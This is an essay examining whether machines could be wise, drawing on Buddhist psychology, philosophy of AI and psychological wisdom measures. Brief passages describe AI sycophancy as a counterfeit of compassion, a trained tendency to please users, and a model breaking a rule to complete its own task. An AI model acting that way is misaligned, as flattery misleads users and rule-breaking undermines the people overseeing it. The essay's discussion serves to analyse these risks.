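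In Theravāda Buddhism, understanding (paññā) is missing from all unwholesome states of mind and from some wholesome ones. Ñāṇamoli (1956), in *Visuddhimagga*, his annotated translation, quotes an old commentary according to which understanding does not occur in a state free of greed and hatred unless the state also has non-delusion as a root. Buddhaghosa gives the example of small children who have watched their relatives give to monks and who cheerfully hand over whatever they are holding. The act is generous, but the children are following a habit and don't understand what makes it good. Modern summaries often say that paññā occurs only in wholesome states, which is nearly right but leaves out people who are already liberated. They have understanding, but Theravāda scholars classify their states of mind as neither wholesome nor unwholesome because these create no new karma.

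The Theravāda recognises something like Aristotle's cleverness. For Buddhaghosa, understanding includes knowing what makes good states of mind grow, knowing what makes harmful ones grow, and being skilled in the means of producing either. Whitcomb's Mephistopheles would need much of this to ruin Faust. But in Theravāda psychology every unwholesome state involves delusion, so Mephistopheles could not be exercising understanding while he plotted. A Sarvāstivādin, however, could say that he was using prajñā unskilfully.

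Some of this disagreement is about words, like the one over Binet's use of "intelligence". Both schools recognise a fallible everyday ability to tell things apart and an infallible liberating insight, but they disagree about how the two are related. For the Sarvāstivādins, the mental factor that distinguishes a tall body from a short one is the same factor that, once purified, ends a person's craving. This suggests continuity between wisdom and at least part of ordinary intelligence. Theravāda scholars treat wrong view as a separate factor, so a person with false beliefs needs something that was absent from the mental states in which they held them. The Yogācāra, a Mahāyāna school, took a position in between, moving prajñā from the list of factors in every mind to those that occur only when a mind ascertains its object.

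The Sarvāstivāda view doesn't imply that enough ordinary discernment would lead to liberation. Vasubandhu reports that the only way to extinguish the defilements is to discern dharmas, the basic elements of experience, and someone could sort bodies by height for a lifetime without beginning to do that. Dhammajoti also describes the school's doctrine that liberated disciples may retain an undefiled kind of ignorance. If this is right, great wisdom doesn't require wide knowledge, and a person who had ended all craving might still not know the way to the next town.

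### Compassion and its enemies

Karuṇā, or compassion, is the wish that beings be free of suffering. Buddhaghosa teaches it in his ninth chapter as a subject for meditation, along with loving-kindness, joy in other people's success, and equanimity. In his account, compassion makes a person unable to bear others' suffering, and it arises when one sees how helpless they are. It succeeds when it makes cruelty subside and fails when it turns into sorrow. Psychologists similarly warn about sharing someone's pain.

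Each of these four attitudes has a far enemy and a near enemy. The far enemy of compassion is its opposite, cruelty, and nobody can be cruel and compassionate towards the same creature at the same moment. The near enemy is more dangerous because it resembles compassion. Buddhaghosa says it is the grief of worldly life, which people feel when they fail to get what they want or remember what they have lost. Both this grief and compassion involve dwelling on misfortune. Suppose a friend of both siblings, close to tears, begs the woman not to send her letter. He may be moved by what the two of them are going through or mourning the family dinners he used to enjoy, and he might not know which. Many modern meditation teachers instead name pity as the near enemy, which fits the psychologists' observation that people who pity a sufferer look down on them.

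These distinctions work less well for machines. A person who faces suffering without cruelty or grief has achieved something, but a chatbot that shows neither may simply have no attitude at all, so their absence is weak evidence of compassion. Sycophancy may be a better candidate for a near enemy of compassion in a machine, because it sounds like kindness and a user who is having a bad week may find it hard to tell the difference.

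### Why wisdom and compassion need each other

Compassion depends on a judgement about what is good for someone. Buddhaghosa illustrates this with a meditator who can't find an obviously wretched person to think about. The meditator may instead choose a prosperous wrongdoer and compare him to a robber on his way to execution. Onlookers give the robber food, perfume and garlands, and he seems to enjoy them, but nobody thinks he is well off, because everyone knows that each step brings him closer to death. Their compassion depends on this knowledge and would be misplaced if they were wrong about where he was going.

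Mahāyāna authors made the connection between wisdom and compassion central to their account of the bodhisattva, partly because they thought compassion without wisdom does not last. The *Vimalakīrti Sutra* warns that compassion based on attachment to the people one helps will make a bodhisattva weary. Someone who needs the person they are helping to recover will take each relapse as a personal defeat. Wisdom is supposed to remove that need and leave the willingness to help. It also makes the help more likely to work, since a person can mean well without knowing what will relieve suffering.

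Wisdom without compassion is also incomplete. A person who saw through their own craving might be content with their own peace and not help anyone else. According to the same sutra, wisdom and skilful means are each a form of bondage without the other. Skilful means include generosity and patience, which are the practical side of compassion. In the eighth century the Indian philosopher Kamalaśīla used these lines in a dispute in Tibet, against people who thought that awakening did not require practising such virtues. Some Mahāyāna authors add that insight into not-self removes the usual reason for putting one's own suffering first.

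The warnings in these arguments would be unnecessary if wisdom and compassion always occurred together. So when Buddhist teachers call the two inseparable, they usually mean that a person needs both to become a Buddha, not that having one guarantees the other. Theravāda authors agree that the Buddha himself had both. Buddhaghosa writes that the Buddha knows what is good and harmful for beings through his omniscience, and that compassion leads him to warn them. The Mahāyāna differs mainly in urging everyone to aim for the same combination.

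If a machine analyzed suffering flawlessly but had no concern for anyone, a Mahāyāna critic would call it seriously deficient, even if its insight were real. Some researchers have gone further and proposed care as the basis for defining intelligence itself.

### Two modern uses of the distinction

*Artificial intelligence in Buddhist perspective* (Promta and Himma, 2008) asks whether there is any legitimate purpose in creating AI and how Buddhist teaching would describe it. Promta and Himma argue that AI is good only as an instrument, so its value depends on what people want it for. People could use it to satisfy the senses and the instinct to survive, as they use most tools, or to transcend those desires. They think Buddhists should prefer transcendence, because the Buddha traced suffering to such desires and made ending suffering the first priority.

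Their argument is close to the argument from ends, since both rest on the claim that technical ability alone doesn't lead to well-chosen goals. But theirs concerns the goals of the people who build and use AI, and it doesn't require the machine to be wise. A chatbot with no prajñā might still serve the higher goal by helping someone notice how much of their day goes on wanting things, just as a bell can help a meditator get up on time.

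*Reconsidering Intelligence* (Cheng, 2026), an essay for Georgetown University's Berkley Center, is about the status of the machine itself and begins with a problem of translation. A common Chinese name for AI combines a word for "man-made" with 智慧 (*zhihui*), which translators into English have rendered as "intelligence", "cognitive ability" or "capacity". But 智慧 is also the everyday Chinese word for wisdom, and Buddhists use it for prajñā. Using this name may therefore seem to grant the machine wisdom before anyone has argued for it. (Speakers in mainland China usually avoid the problem by using 智能 instead.) Cheng insists on distinguishing artificial intelligence, human intelligence and prajñā.

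Cheng argues that whether AI could have prajñā depends chiefly on whether it has autonomy. On this view, a system that only carries out programmed instructions would remain an object even if it reproduced the words of the Buddha. Cheng is right that reproducing the words is not enough, and Buddhaghosa's separation of hearing from meditation supports this. Autonomy is a less convincing test. Nobody writes a language model's answers in advance, so a defender of AI could claim that models already have some autonomy. It would still not follow that they are wise, since the villager in the coin simile is as autonomous as the money-changer but lacks his understanding.

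Cheng may mean something richer by autonomy, because the essay contrasts a mechanical object with a living subject that has consciousness and spiritual discernment. In that case, the argument depends mostly on consciousness and discernment. Buddhaghosa kept understanding separate from acting unprompted. The children who give to monks do so without being urged and without understanding the gift. He also describes a man who understands why giving is good but hesitates, and gives only because others press him.

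## Could a machine be wise in principle?

If Buddhaghosa is right about the reluctant giver, a machine's lack of autonomy would not by itself rule out wisdom. Philosophers have offered other arguments that a machine could never be wise. Each must show both that wisdom requires some quality and that no machine could have it, and most are much more convincing on the first point than on the second.

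### Choosing what to aim at

Cheng-hung Tsai, the skill theorist, has discussed an argument against artificial wisdom. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A wise agent can deliberate about the final goal of the domain in which it acts.
2. An intelligent machine cannot deliberate about the final goal of its domain.
3. So an intelligent machine cannot be wise.

The final goal of a domain is what people working in it ultimately try to achieve, such as health in medicine. A program may be very good at finding the treatment that would give a patient the most extra months. But if it can't consider whether extra months are what matters for a woman of ninety who wants to go home, it lacks something a wise doctor has. Practical wisdom covers the whole of life, so a fully wise agent would have to think in this way about what it is to live well.

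Tsai holds that artificial wisdom is possible both in principle and in practice, according to the abstract of his 2020 paper on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. His theory of human wisdom has faced a very similar objection, that people can have a skill without deliberating about what it is for. In *Wisdom: A Skill Theory* (2023) he argues that experts, at least, can and should deliberate about final ends. If he is right, having a skill does not confine an agent to choosing means, and anyone who thinks machines are confined in this way needs a reason specific to machines.

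People can deliberate about a final end by working out what it would consist of. Aristotle remarks that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but the doctor may still have to work out what healing would be for a particular patient. A machine could presumably do this too, but it isn't enough for wisdom. Bostrom's sand-counting AI might think carefully about whether a chip of shell counts as a grain of sand without ever considering whether the counting is worth doing.

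The second premise was more plausible when the best-known intelligent machines played games. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not consider whether winning at chess mattered. A language model can discuss whether chess is worth a person's time and, if the woman with the letter asks, whether peace at home is what she should want most. It can also question her request without being asked.

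A defender of the premise will say that producing text about goals is different from deliberating about them, because deliberation must be able to change what the agent does next. Language models partly pass this test. If a model concludes early in a conversation that the letter would defeat the woman's purpose, this usually affects the rest of its advice. But the conversation normally doesn't change the settings that came from training, so the model has the same tendencies with the next user. By contrast, a person who decides that they have cared too much about money can start to live differently, perhaps for the rest of their life.

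This difference comes from how developers currently run models. Developers could let a model's conclusions about its goals feed back into its training. They have good reason to be wary, since the conclusions might be bad, but that doesn't make it impossible. People don't choose the values they start with either. They get them from parents and neighbours, and later revise them using standards they mostly got from the same people.

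Even if the argument were sound, it would not count against wise output. A system that could never revise its own ends might still write replies that help people revise theirs. The argument is a stronger objection to a wise disposition. If training has left a model with a slightly wrong goal, such as pleasing whoever is asking, it will keep giving bad advice unless it or someone else corrects the goal. The argument is strongest against wisdom in the full sense, on accounts that require a wise person's ends to be their own.

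### Weizenbaum's two claims

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It worked by matching patterns of words, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists suggested that similar programs could treat patients. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom.

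This sentence contains a factual claim and a moral one, and they need different support. The factual claim was about the computers of 1976, and later machines could make it out of date. But Weizenbaum had a more lasting reason for it. He thought that human intelligence grows out of having a body, a childhood and needs that only other people can meet, so a computer's intelligence, however great, would always be alien to human concerns. This argument about what wisdom depends on is only as strong as the arguments about embodiment below.

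The moral claim does not depend entirely on the factual one. Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in some legal or psychiatric cases, but he thought it should not make them, because it would reach them on a basis that no human being should accept. Evidence that a model gives excellent advice would therefore not have changed his mind about judges. We also cannot infer from his view about judges whether a machine is wise. Someone might think a machine wise and still want a human judge, because a court owes a defendant a hearing from someone who has to answer for the sentence. A person who is certain that no machine is wise might still be glad of a machine's help with a difficult letter if the alternative is no help at all.

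### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a more detailed case in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for the kind of calculation computers excel at, including learning from data. He defined judgement as careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. An agent with judgement can distinguish its picture of the world from the world itself, takes responsibility for getting the world right, and gives up the picture when the two conflict.

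In the case of the woman's letter, the model's only information about her brother comes from her. A counsellor with good judgement would remember that she was hearing one person's description of a man she had never met. A language model can write this caveat, and often does. Smith, who agreed with the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn, would have asked whether it matters to the model.

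Smith argued that the AI of his time consisted of reckoning systems, and that improving them in the same direction would not give them judgement. He did not argue that only human beings could have it. How well his prediction has held up depends on what commitment means. It could mean a steady tendency to check one's picture against the facts and abandon it when it fails, even when the user prefers it and would reward the model for keeping it. A machine could have commitment in this sense, and researchers could test for it. If commitment means caring about the brother himself, such tests would not settle whether a machine has it, and Smith's argument applies only to judgement in the full sense.

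### Whether anyone can write the rules

Another objection is that machines follow rules and wisdom does not reduce to rules. Spence (2023), in *Smart Machines and Wise Guys*, quotes a version from Jason Swartwood and Valerie Tiberius. Suppose some principle captured everything that matters, for example that the right action is the one likely to produce the most happiness in the long run. Then a person with no virtue could get reliable guidance from it by looking into the likely consequences. Virtue ethicists (philosophers who, like Aristotle, put good character at the centre of ethics) think no principle captures everything that matters. If they are right, a reliable understanding of how to live has to come from some kind of experience and reflection.

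This objection is strong against a machine whose designers write down its moral rules in advance, but much weaker against one that learns from examples. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) starts from a similar Aristotelian premise and concludes, more hopefully, that if practical wisdom can't be programmed in advance, a machine would have to learn it. A critic may reply that a learning machine still runs a program made of rules. But those rules describe how to adjust numbers, and they aren't rules about how to live, just as the laws of chemistry in a person's brain aren't rules about how to treat a brother.

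Groff and Symons (2023) see more of an obstacle here. They chose Aristotle's model of moral agency partly because his idea of full virtue is hard to capture in a straightforward algorithm, and they think the model can help to show the possible limits of artificial wisdom. They also point out that a machine would have to meet different requirements under other moral theories. An existentialist would require free will and the ability to express it authentically, and a Platonist would require that the form of the Good could compel the machine. The conclusion that no machine could be a moral agent therefore depends on a theory of moral agency, and people who reject the theory have no reason to accept the conclusion.

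A learning machine also needs something to learn from. *Tentatively against making AIs wise*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively, and draws an analogy with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo learned from vast numbers of games to pick out promising moves, much as an experienced player does at a glance, and another part searched through what might follow. The analogy makes machine intuition easy to imagine, but every game of Go ends with a winner, which gave AlphaGo's training a clear measure of success that advisers in family quarrels rarely get.

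Language models have a partial substitute for experience, because people write about how their decisions turned out. Memoirs, court records and letters to advice columnists describe many more estrangements than any counsellor could see in a career. But people may never write about decisions they are ashamed of or have stopped thinking about. A model that learned from these accounts might therefore give excellent advice in the situations people write about and poor advice in others. It would then give some wise advice without having a fully wise disposition.

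### A body and something to lose

The biologist Francisco Varela, a practising Buddhist, argued in *Ethical Know-How* (1999) that ethics consists mostly of skilled responses. On his account, a wise person sees what a situation calls for and does it, usually without working it out from principles. He drew on the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that people become good by extending such responses to cases where the need is less obvious. For Varela, these responses belong to a living body that has to cope with its surroundings and whose needs give those surroundings meaning.

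Crockett, in *What AI Can't Know*, an essay in the Buddhist magazine *Lion's Roar*, also holds that ethical wisdom is embodied, and adds that it is relational because people cultivate it in one another's company. Crockett describes lying in the grass with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Crockett was distracted that day and worried for weeks about having wasted what might have been their last time together. Some Buddhist teachers are now hiring companies to make digital avatars that could go on teaching after they die. An avatar of Halifax might be able to repeat everything she has taught, but it could not be physically present with a student as Halifax was with Crockett.

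Crockett also sees why the idea of a Buddhist AI appeals to people. Humans are forgetful and rash, and they give in to fear and desire. A machine has no bodily temptations, can quote any scripture, and is available in the middle of the night. One could add that Buddhists train for years to weaken impulses that a machine may never have had.

People seem to become wise through having bodies and relationships, but it doesn't follow that this is the only way. Children learn grammar from people who talk to them, and for a long time this was the only way anyone had seen it learned, but language models now write grammatically after training on text. Grammar is an easy case, because a large body of text contains nearly everything there is to know about it. Such text contains much less of what Crockett learned under the aspens. Someone can read that time with a teacher is precious and still spend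 the afternoon thinking about something else, as Crockett did despite presumably knowing this already.

A body, mortality and having something at stake may each contribute to wisdom. A body gives a person information. A counsellor in the same room as the woman might see her hands shaking, which a model reading only her typing would miss. Cameras and microphones could supply some of this information, so this looks like a practical limitation.

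Mortality forces people to choose, because they can't do everything. An adviser who had never faced this might recommend waiting without considering how much of a person's limited time it would use up. But a being may not have to be mortal to understand mortals, just as a childless teacher can understand a good deal about parents. The ancient Greeks considered Athena a goddess of wisdom even though she could not die.

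Having something at stake is harder to replace. Allen and Wallach, in *Wise machines?* (2011), retell a case from the neurologist Antonio Damasio about a patient with damage to the brain circuits that process emotion. The man had above-average intelligence but reported very few emotions. When Damasio offered him two dates for an appointment, he compared them for several minutes without deciding, then accepted the one Damasio picked. Allen and Wallach connect this with what computer scientists call the frame problem, which is how to determine what knowledge is relevant to a task. Knowledge about camels seems irrelevant to planning a trip to Mars until the planner starts to think about saving water. People can't consider everything, and they use emotions to judge which decisions deserve effort and when to stop.

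The case shows that a human brain needs emotion to make sensible choices. A machine might do the same job by other means, and language models do not in fact get stuck over appointment dates. Whether they give the right weight to the right considerations is another matter. A model might spend as much effort on the wording of the woman's letter as on whether she should send it, because nothing in its own life depends on the difference. If a machine had some reliable way of telling what matters to the people it advises, however, it is not clear what a stake of its own would add to its judgement. It would add something to wisdom in the full sense if, as Varela thought, wisdom is a living creature's way of coping with its world. (Whether a machine could have feelings is a separate question, and matters more for compassion.)

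The Catholic Church also ties understanding to the body and to relationships, but for different reasons. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, describes intelligence as a capacity of the whole human person, a unity of body and soul who lives in relationship with others and is open to truth and goodness. AI can perform tasks that people need intelligence for, but the note describes it as a product of human intelligence rather than another form of it. If wisdom requires the kind of soul the Church describes, no advance in engineering could make a machine wise. This settles the question only for people who accept the theology. Most Buddhists deny that anyone has a permanent soul, so a Buddhist who agrees with the Vatican about machines has to argue from embodiment and relationships alone.

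### The case for artificial wisdom

Allen and Wallach believe there are no sound arguments from first principles that a machine could or couldn't be wise. They point out that human societies have no reliable method for producing wise teachers, even if people recognise good teaching when they see it. So they think it should not be surprising that engineers and philosophers do not yet know how to give such qualities to machines.

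Their main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had a small part of Socrates' ability to recognise his own ignorance. Because *Jeopardy!* penalises wrong answers heavily, Watson estimated the relative likelihood of its three best candidates and tried to answer only if the top one passed a threshold. A statistician's analysis found that when Watson did try, it was wrong only 10 per cent of the time. On the 26 occasions when its top candidate fell below the threshold, that candidate would have been right almost 20 per cent of the time.

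Allen and Wallach explain how much a quiz leaves out. A quiz question has an answer that somebody already knows, and contestants can't look things up. Outside a quiz, a wise person has to judge when a little more effort might help and when to stop. Allen and Wallach also describe the computers that approve or refuse credit card payments as "ethically blind". These computers have no information about how a refusal might affect the customer, and they do not register that it is missing. They have no way to find it out and no concept of why it might matter.

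This description no longer fully fits language models. A model can ask the customer what the payment is for and explain why refusing it would be serious if the customer were buying medicine. In another of Allen and Wallach's examples, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested that Watson would notice nothing unusual about a series of clues that all had the answer "Watson", such as Sherlock Holmes's companion and one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA. A current language model would very probably notice. These abilities don't make models wise, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that machines can never gain what they lack at one time.

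The philosopher John Sullins uses the term "artificial phronesis" for a functional equivalent of practical wisdom in a machine, which would play the same role in ethical decisions but may work differently. He has left open whether anyone can build it, but thinks a machine would need it to be an ethical agent. The idea usefully separates what practical wisdom does from how humans acquire it. An Aristotelian could object that practical wisdom includes wanting the right things, so a system that played the same role without wanting anything would have only something resembling it. That objection concerns wisdom in the full sense, and the machine would still have at least a wise disposition if the equivalent worked in new and difficult cases.

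Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023), in *From Knowledge to Wisdom*, try to say precisely what such a machine would have to do. They begin with the saying that wisdom is the right use of knowledge. They arrive at a definition on which an agent is wise when it applies knowledge correctly, through effective behaviour that aims to create practical and ethical value. Their formal version has four parts:

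- *D* is the domain in which the agent acts.
- *T* is a theory of what there is to know about *D* and how to infer more.
- *E* is a theory of the ethical values the agent should respect.
- *Φ* is a specification of the agent's behaviour. For any situation *s*ₜ, and given how the agent behaved in the earlier situations *s*₁ to *s*ₜ₋₁, it prescribes what the agent should do. Following it has to create practical and ethical value at every step.

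Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call a *Φ* that meets these conditions a "sagely specification". An agent is wise in *D* if its behaviour fits such a specification in every situation it may encounter.

The definition does not specify how the agent does this, so the agent need not be conscious or able to learn. In principle, an enormous table listing the right response to every possible history would qualify. The definition therefore describes a wise disposition, and it is very demanding, since a single foolish act would disqualify the agent. By that standard, no human being has ever been wise about life in general. Wisdom in this sense is also relative to a domain. An autonomous car might be wise on the roads its makers prepared it for but behave badly in a medieval town.

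Most of the difficulty lies in *E*. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that an agent may act foolishly if the theories are too simple, and they class this as a design flaw because the agent is following its specification exactly. But working out what belongs in *E* is a large part of what people want from a wise person. If the designers must do this, the machine's wisdom depends on theirs. To improve *E* on its own, a machine would need something like the deliberation about ends that Tsai discusses.

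Wiedermann and van Leeuwen think that major language models already have some degree of artificial wisdom, but they also call this wisdom "illusory". They mean partly that a model's contact with the world is indirect, through what people have written. They still expect models to help people make wiser decisions. Models could do this even if their own wisdom is illusory, just as a good anthology of letters can help someone write a better letter to her brother even though it contains nothing about him.

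*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) explains why a machine might give good answers without having a disposition to be wise. A system trained on human deliberation may acquire patterns of reasoning that look wise but are not guaranteed to hold in situations unlike those in its training. People who deliberately try to break the system can expose the difference between these patterns and a wise disposition. The paper proposes building wisdom in as a fixed structure of commitments that governs what the system may pursue. One of its models is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

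Odysseus's ropes worked without any intelligence, so the paper concludes that wisdom can exist without continuous deliberation. But the wisdom was in Odysseus, who foresaw what he would want when he heard the song. If the ship had caught fire, the ropes would have killed him. Fixed commitments could make a machine's conduct much more reliable, and may be worth having for that reason. They would make it wise only if something in the system could also recognise when a commitment had stopped serving its purpose, as Willa would with her advice about staying close to one's siblings.

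### Wisdom shared between people and machines

Spence asks whether there could be "mediated wisdom", which would not belong to the person or the machine alone. The question draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's argument that moral agency can be distributed between people and technology. Verbeek's example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which gives parents information about the health of the foetus and so changes which decisions they face and what they consider in making them. He concludes that the moral decision comes from the parents and the technology together. Spence wants any account of mediated wisdom to leave people's moral agency under their own control.

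The scan is an imperfect analogy for wisdom. It changes what the parents have to decide but doesn't help them decide well, and the same image could lead one couple to a thoughtful choice and another to a panicked one. For wisdom to be shared, the machine would have to improve the judgement, not just inform it. A language model might do this for the woman by asking what she would want to have said if her brother fell ill next year. She knows him and will live with the outcome, while the model can draw on what many other families have written. Together they might judge better than either could alone, even if the model has no wisdom of its own.

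Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, apply practical wisdom to this kind of partnership. They treat practical wisdom as a set of abilities that people can develop to different degrees in different domains. A tennis player, for example, may be wiser about her forehand than her backhand. It requires broad knowledge and skill, and an awareness of one's own limits and those of one's surroundings. Karlan and Allen want engineers to design the machines as wisely as possible and users to practise in realistic settings.

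They begin with a failed partnership between a person and a machine. In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if it made a mistake. It had been driving well, so she had mostly been looking at her phone. A woman was crossing the road with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The software tried several times to classify what was in front of the car but never recognised a pedestrian, and by the time the employee saw her it was too late. The software had far more driving experience than any person could gain in a lifetime, but the partnership lacked someone who understood that this experience might not cover a woman pushing a bicycle across a highway at night.

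Good performance can make this kind of failure more likely, because it gives people less reason to pay attention. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that AI may undermine people's practical wisdom, according to an abstract by Tsai and a co-author on PhilPeople. People develop judgement by using it, and they use it less when a machine decides for them. This may matter even if the machine's decisions are usually better, because somebody still has to notice when they aren't. For example, a woman who has relied on a model to settle her family quarrels may struggle to notice when it is wrong about a new one.

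## How is wisdom measured, and how do language models do?

Researchers who compare the advice of language models need a standard of good judgement that several people can apply in the same way. Psychologists have been developing such standards since the 1980s. Some ask participants to talk through a difficult problem and have raters score the answers, while others ask participants to describe themselves on a questionnaire. A language model can be scored by either method, but the two scores would not mean the same thing.

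### Scoring an answer to a dilemma

The psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin developed the best-known scoring method. According to Johnson and colleagues, the Berlin model defines wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. This expertise combines knowledge, for instance about human nature, with sensitivity to context, differences in values, and uncertainty. In one of the Berlin problems, a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Participants think aloud about what one should consider and do, and trained raters score the transcripts from 1 to 7 on five criteria.

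Suppose a participant says he would start out against a girl marrying at fifteen, because most who do probably regret it. But he would ask her why she is in such a hurry, since she might be pregnant or trying to get away from home. He adds that in some places and periods nobody would have found the marriage odd. He would suggest a year's engagement, and he admits that he can't tell how things would turn out. The invented ratings below show how the criteria work.

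| Criterion | What this answer contains | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts about life | Reasons why a girl might want to marry so young | 5 |
| Knowledge of what to do | A talk with her and a delay, but nothing about the law or about help if she is unsafe at home | 4 |
| Awareness of context | Her family, her stage of life, other cultures and periods | 6 |
| Awareness that values differ | Takes her wish seriously without giving up his own view | 5 |
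| Handling of uncertainty | Admits he can't predict the outcome and proposes a step she can reverse | 6 |

The average is 5.2, higher than most people scored in the Berlin studies. Someone who just replied that fifteen is far too young would get low ratings on nearly everything, even if that is the right conclusion about this girl, because the raters score the reasoning and not the conclusion. This way of scoring is a problem when the participant is a language model. A model trained on thousands of advice columns can easily mention context, other people's values and uncertainty, and it may also have been trained on the articles in which the Berlin group published its problems and sample answers.

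The sociologist Monika Ardelt objected to the Berlin method long before anyone applied it to language models. She argued that wisdom belongs to persons and that writing it down turns it into theoretical knowledge, which a reader can have without being any wiser. If she is right, a high Berlin score shows that someone knows what wise people say. That may be decent evidence of wisdom in a person, who usually learned it from experience, but it is much weaker evidence in a system that learned it from text.

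### Asking people about themselves

Ardelt's own test, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, is a 39-item questionnaire. Its dimensions are cognitive (wanting to understand life as it is), reflective (looking at things from several sides, including one's own part in them) and compassionate. People who agree that ignorance is bliss score lower on the cognitive dimension. A newer scale, SD-WISE, has 24 items. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)* quotes some of them, including "I am good at perceiving how others are feeling" and "I have trouble making decisions". Agreeing with the second lowers the wisdom score.

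Such items can cover things that a five-minute answer cannot, such as how someone has treated people over the years. But they depend on the person knowing and admitting the truth, and unwise people may be the least likely to know it. A model's answers are even harder to interpret, because a model that agrees it is able to recover well from emotional stress is describing a history it may not have.

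Robert Sternberg's balance theory has no comparable standard questionnaire, but it gives raters specific things to look for. Under the theory, a wise person balances their own interests, other people's and society's, over the short and long term, and then decides whether to adapt to a situation, change it or leave it. The woman with the letter has decided to leave, so a rater using the theory would check whether she had considered adapting to her situation or changing it, and what each would mean for her children in ten years.

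Igor Grossmann, a lead author on the paper by Johnson and colleagues, has used both methods. In his think-aloud studies, as The Financial Gazette describes them, participants read letters to the advice column Dear Abby and newspaper articles about international conflicts, then said how each situation might unfold and why they thought so. Grossmann and others also developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, a questionnaire about how a person thinks through one specific conflict. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* lists its five dimensions: considering other people's perspectives, recognizing change and the different ways things may go, recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, searching for a compromise, and seeing the event as an outside observer would. Asking about one event makes it harder for people to answer with a flattering general picture of themselves, though they can still misremember.

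These measures come from quite different theories, and *How to measure wisdom* warns researchers from other fields that choosing between them is not easy. Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, writes that after twenty years of studying wisdom she could produce an answer that raters would probably score as wise, but that in family conflicts and useless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. In terms of the three claims about machines, she can produce wise output on request but doubts that her disposition always matches it.

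Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, try to explain the gap. In their model, knowledge and self-reflection lead to wise behaviour only to the extent that a person is also curious about the situation, cares about the others in it and can manage their own emotions. Someone who lacks these may understand a quarrel perfectly and still make it worse. A language model has no temper, so one common reason people fail to act on what they know may not apply to it. Other things can still stop it from acting on what it knows, such as a trained tendency to please the user.

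### Do wise people have to be intelligent?

In a 2013 paper, Grossmann and four colleagues compared wise reasoning with intelligence in a random sample of about 240 American adults. People who reasoned more wisely about social conflicts were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and spent less time brooding. This held after the researchers controlled for social class, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence was not associated with well-being, which suggests that the two scores measure different qualities. The study does not show that wise reasoning makes people happy, because people whose lives are going well may find it easier to be fair to an opponent.

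In 2023 Mengxi Dong, Nic Weststrate and Marc Fournier published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering thirty years of research on wisdom. They separated tests in which raters score a performance from questionnaires in which people rate themselves. Both kinds of score correlated with openness to experience and with well-being, but each also had correlates that the other lacked, so no single figure describes how closely wisdom and intelligence are related. An answer on the Berlin test depends on what someone can put into words in a few minutes, so it probably reflects verbal intelligence more than agreement with a questionnaire statement about ignorance does.

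A low correlation between wisdom and intelligence scores does not prove that the two differ in kind, because measures of wisdom can correlate about as weakly with each other. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports correlations of only 0.19 to 0.39 between the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale and other measures of wisdom. A correlation of 0.2 with an intelligence test would fall within that range.

Part of the trouble is measurement error, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. The standard formula is

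*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)*

When people took the wise-reasoning scale again two years later, their two scores correlated at 0.48. Suppose an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. The square root of 0.48 × 0.9 is about 0.66, so even if a person's lasting wisdom and intelligence rose and fell together perfectly, a researcher would observe a correlation of only 0.66. An observed correlation of 0.2 would imply a true one of about 0.3. (The figure of 0.48 is a harsh estimate of reliability, since some people really do become wiser or more foolish in two years.)

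A perfect measure of wisdom would not settle the matter either. A correlation between intelligence and wisdom describes differences among people, within the human range, but the argument from ends is about what any amount of intelligence would guarantee. A high correlation also would not show that wisdom is a form of intelligence, since two different qualities can rise and fall together.

### Solomon's paradox

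King Solomon gave his subjects famously wise judgements but, by the Bible's account, managed his own life badly. In 2014, Grossmann and the psychologist Ethan Kross named a pattern after him, in which people reason more wisely about others' problems than about their own. In three experiments with 693 participants, some imagined that their own partner had been unfaithful and others that a friend's partner had. Those who thought about the friend reasoned more wisely, in that they were more willing to admit what they did not know, consider the other people involved and look for a compromise. The difference disappeared when the researchers told participants to think about their own case as if it were happening to someone else. Older adults showed the same pattern as younger ones, although wise reasoning does seem to improve with experience in some of Grossmann's other work.

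This result separates wisdom from intelligence more clearly than a correlation does. The participants were no less intelligent when they reasoned about their own marriages, so something else must have lowered their scores. But they had failed to apply an ability they already had, and a change of viewpoint was enough to bring it back. An intelligent person might learn to overcome that failure.

A chatbot giving advice is always in the easier position, because the quarrels it hears about are someone else's. Its good scores on other people's dilemmas may be weak evidence of how it would act when its own task was at stake, such as when it could finish a job only by breaking a rule. The comparison with people is imperfect, since nobody knows whether a model is involved in its tasks in the way a husband is involved in his marriage. Still, a test that includes only other people's family problems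 would leave out the situations in which people find it hardest to be wise.

### The weak link in Johnson and colleagues' account

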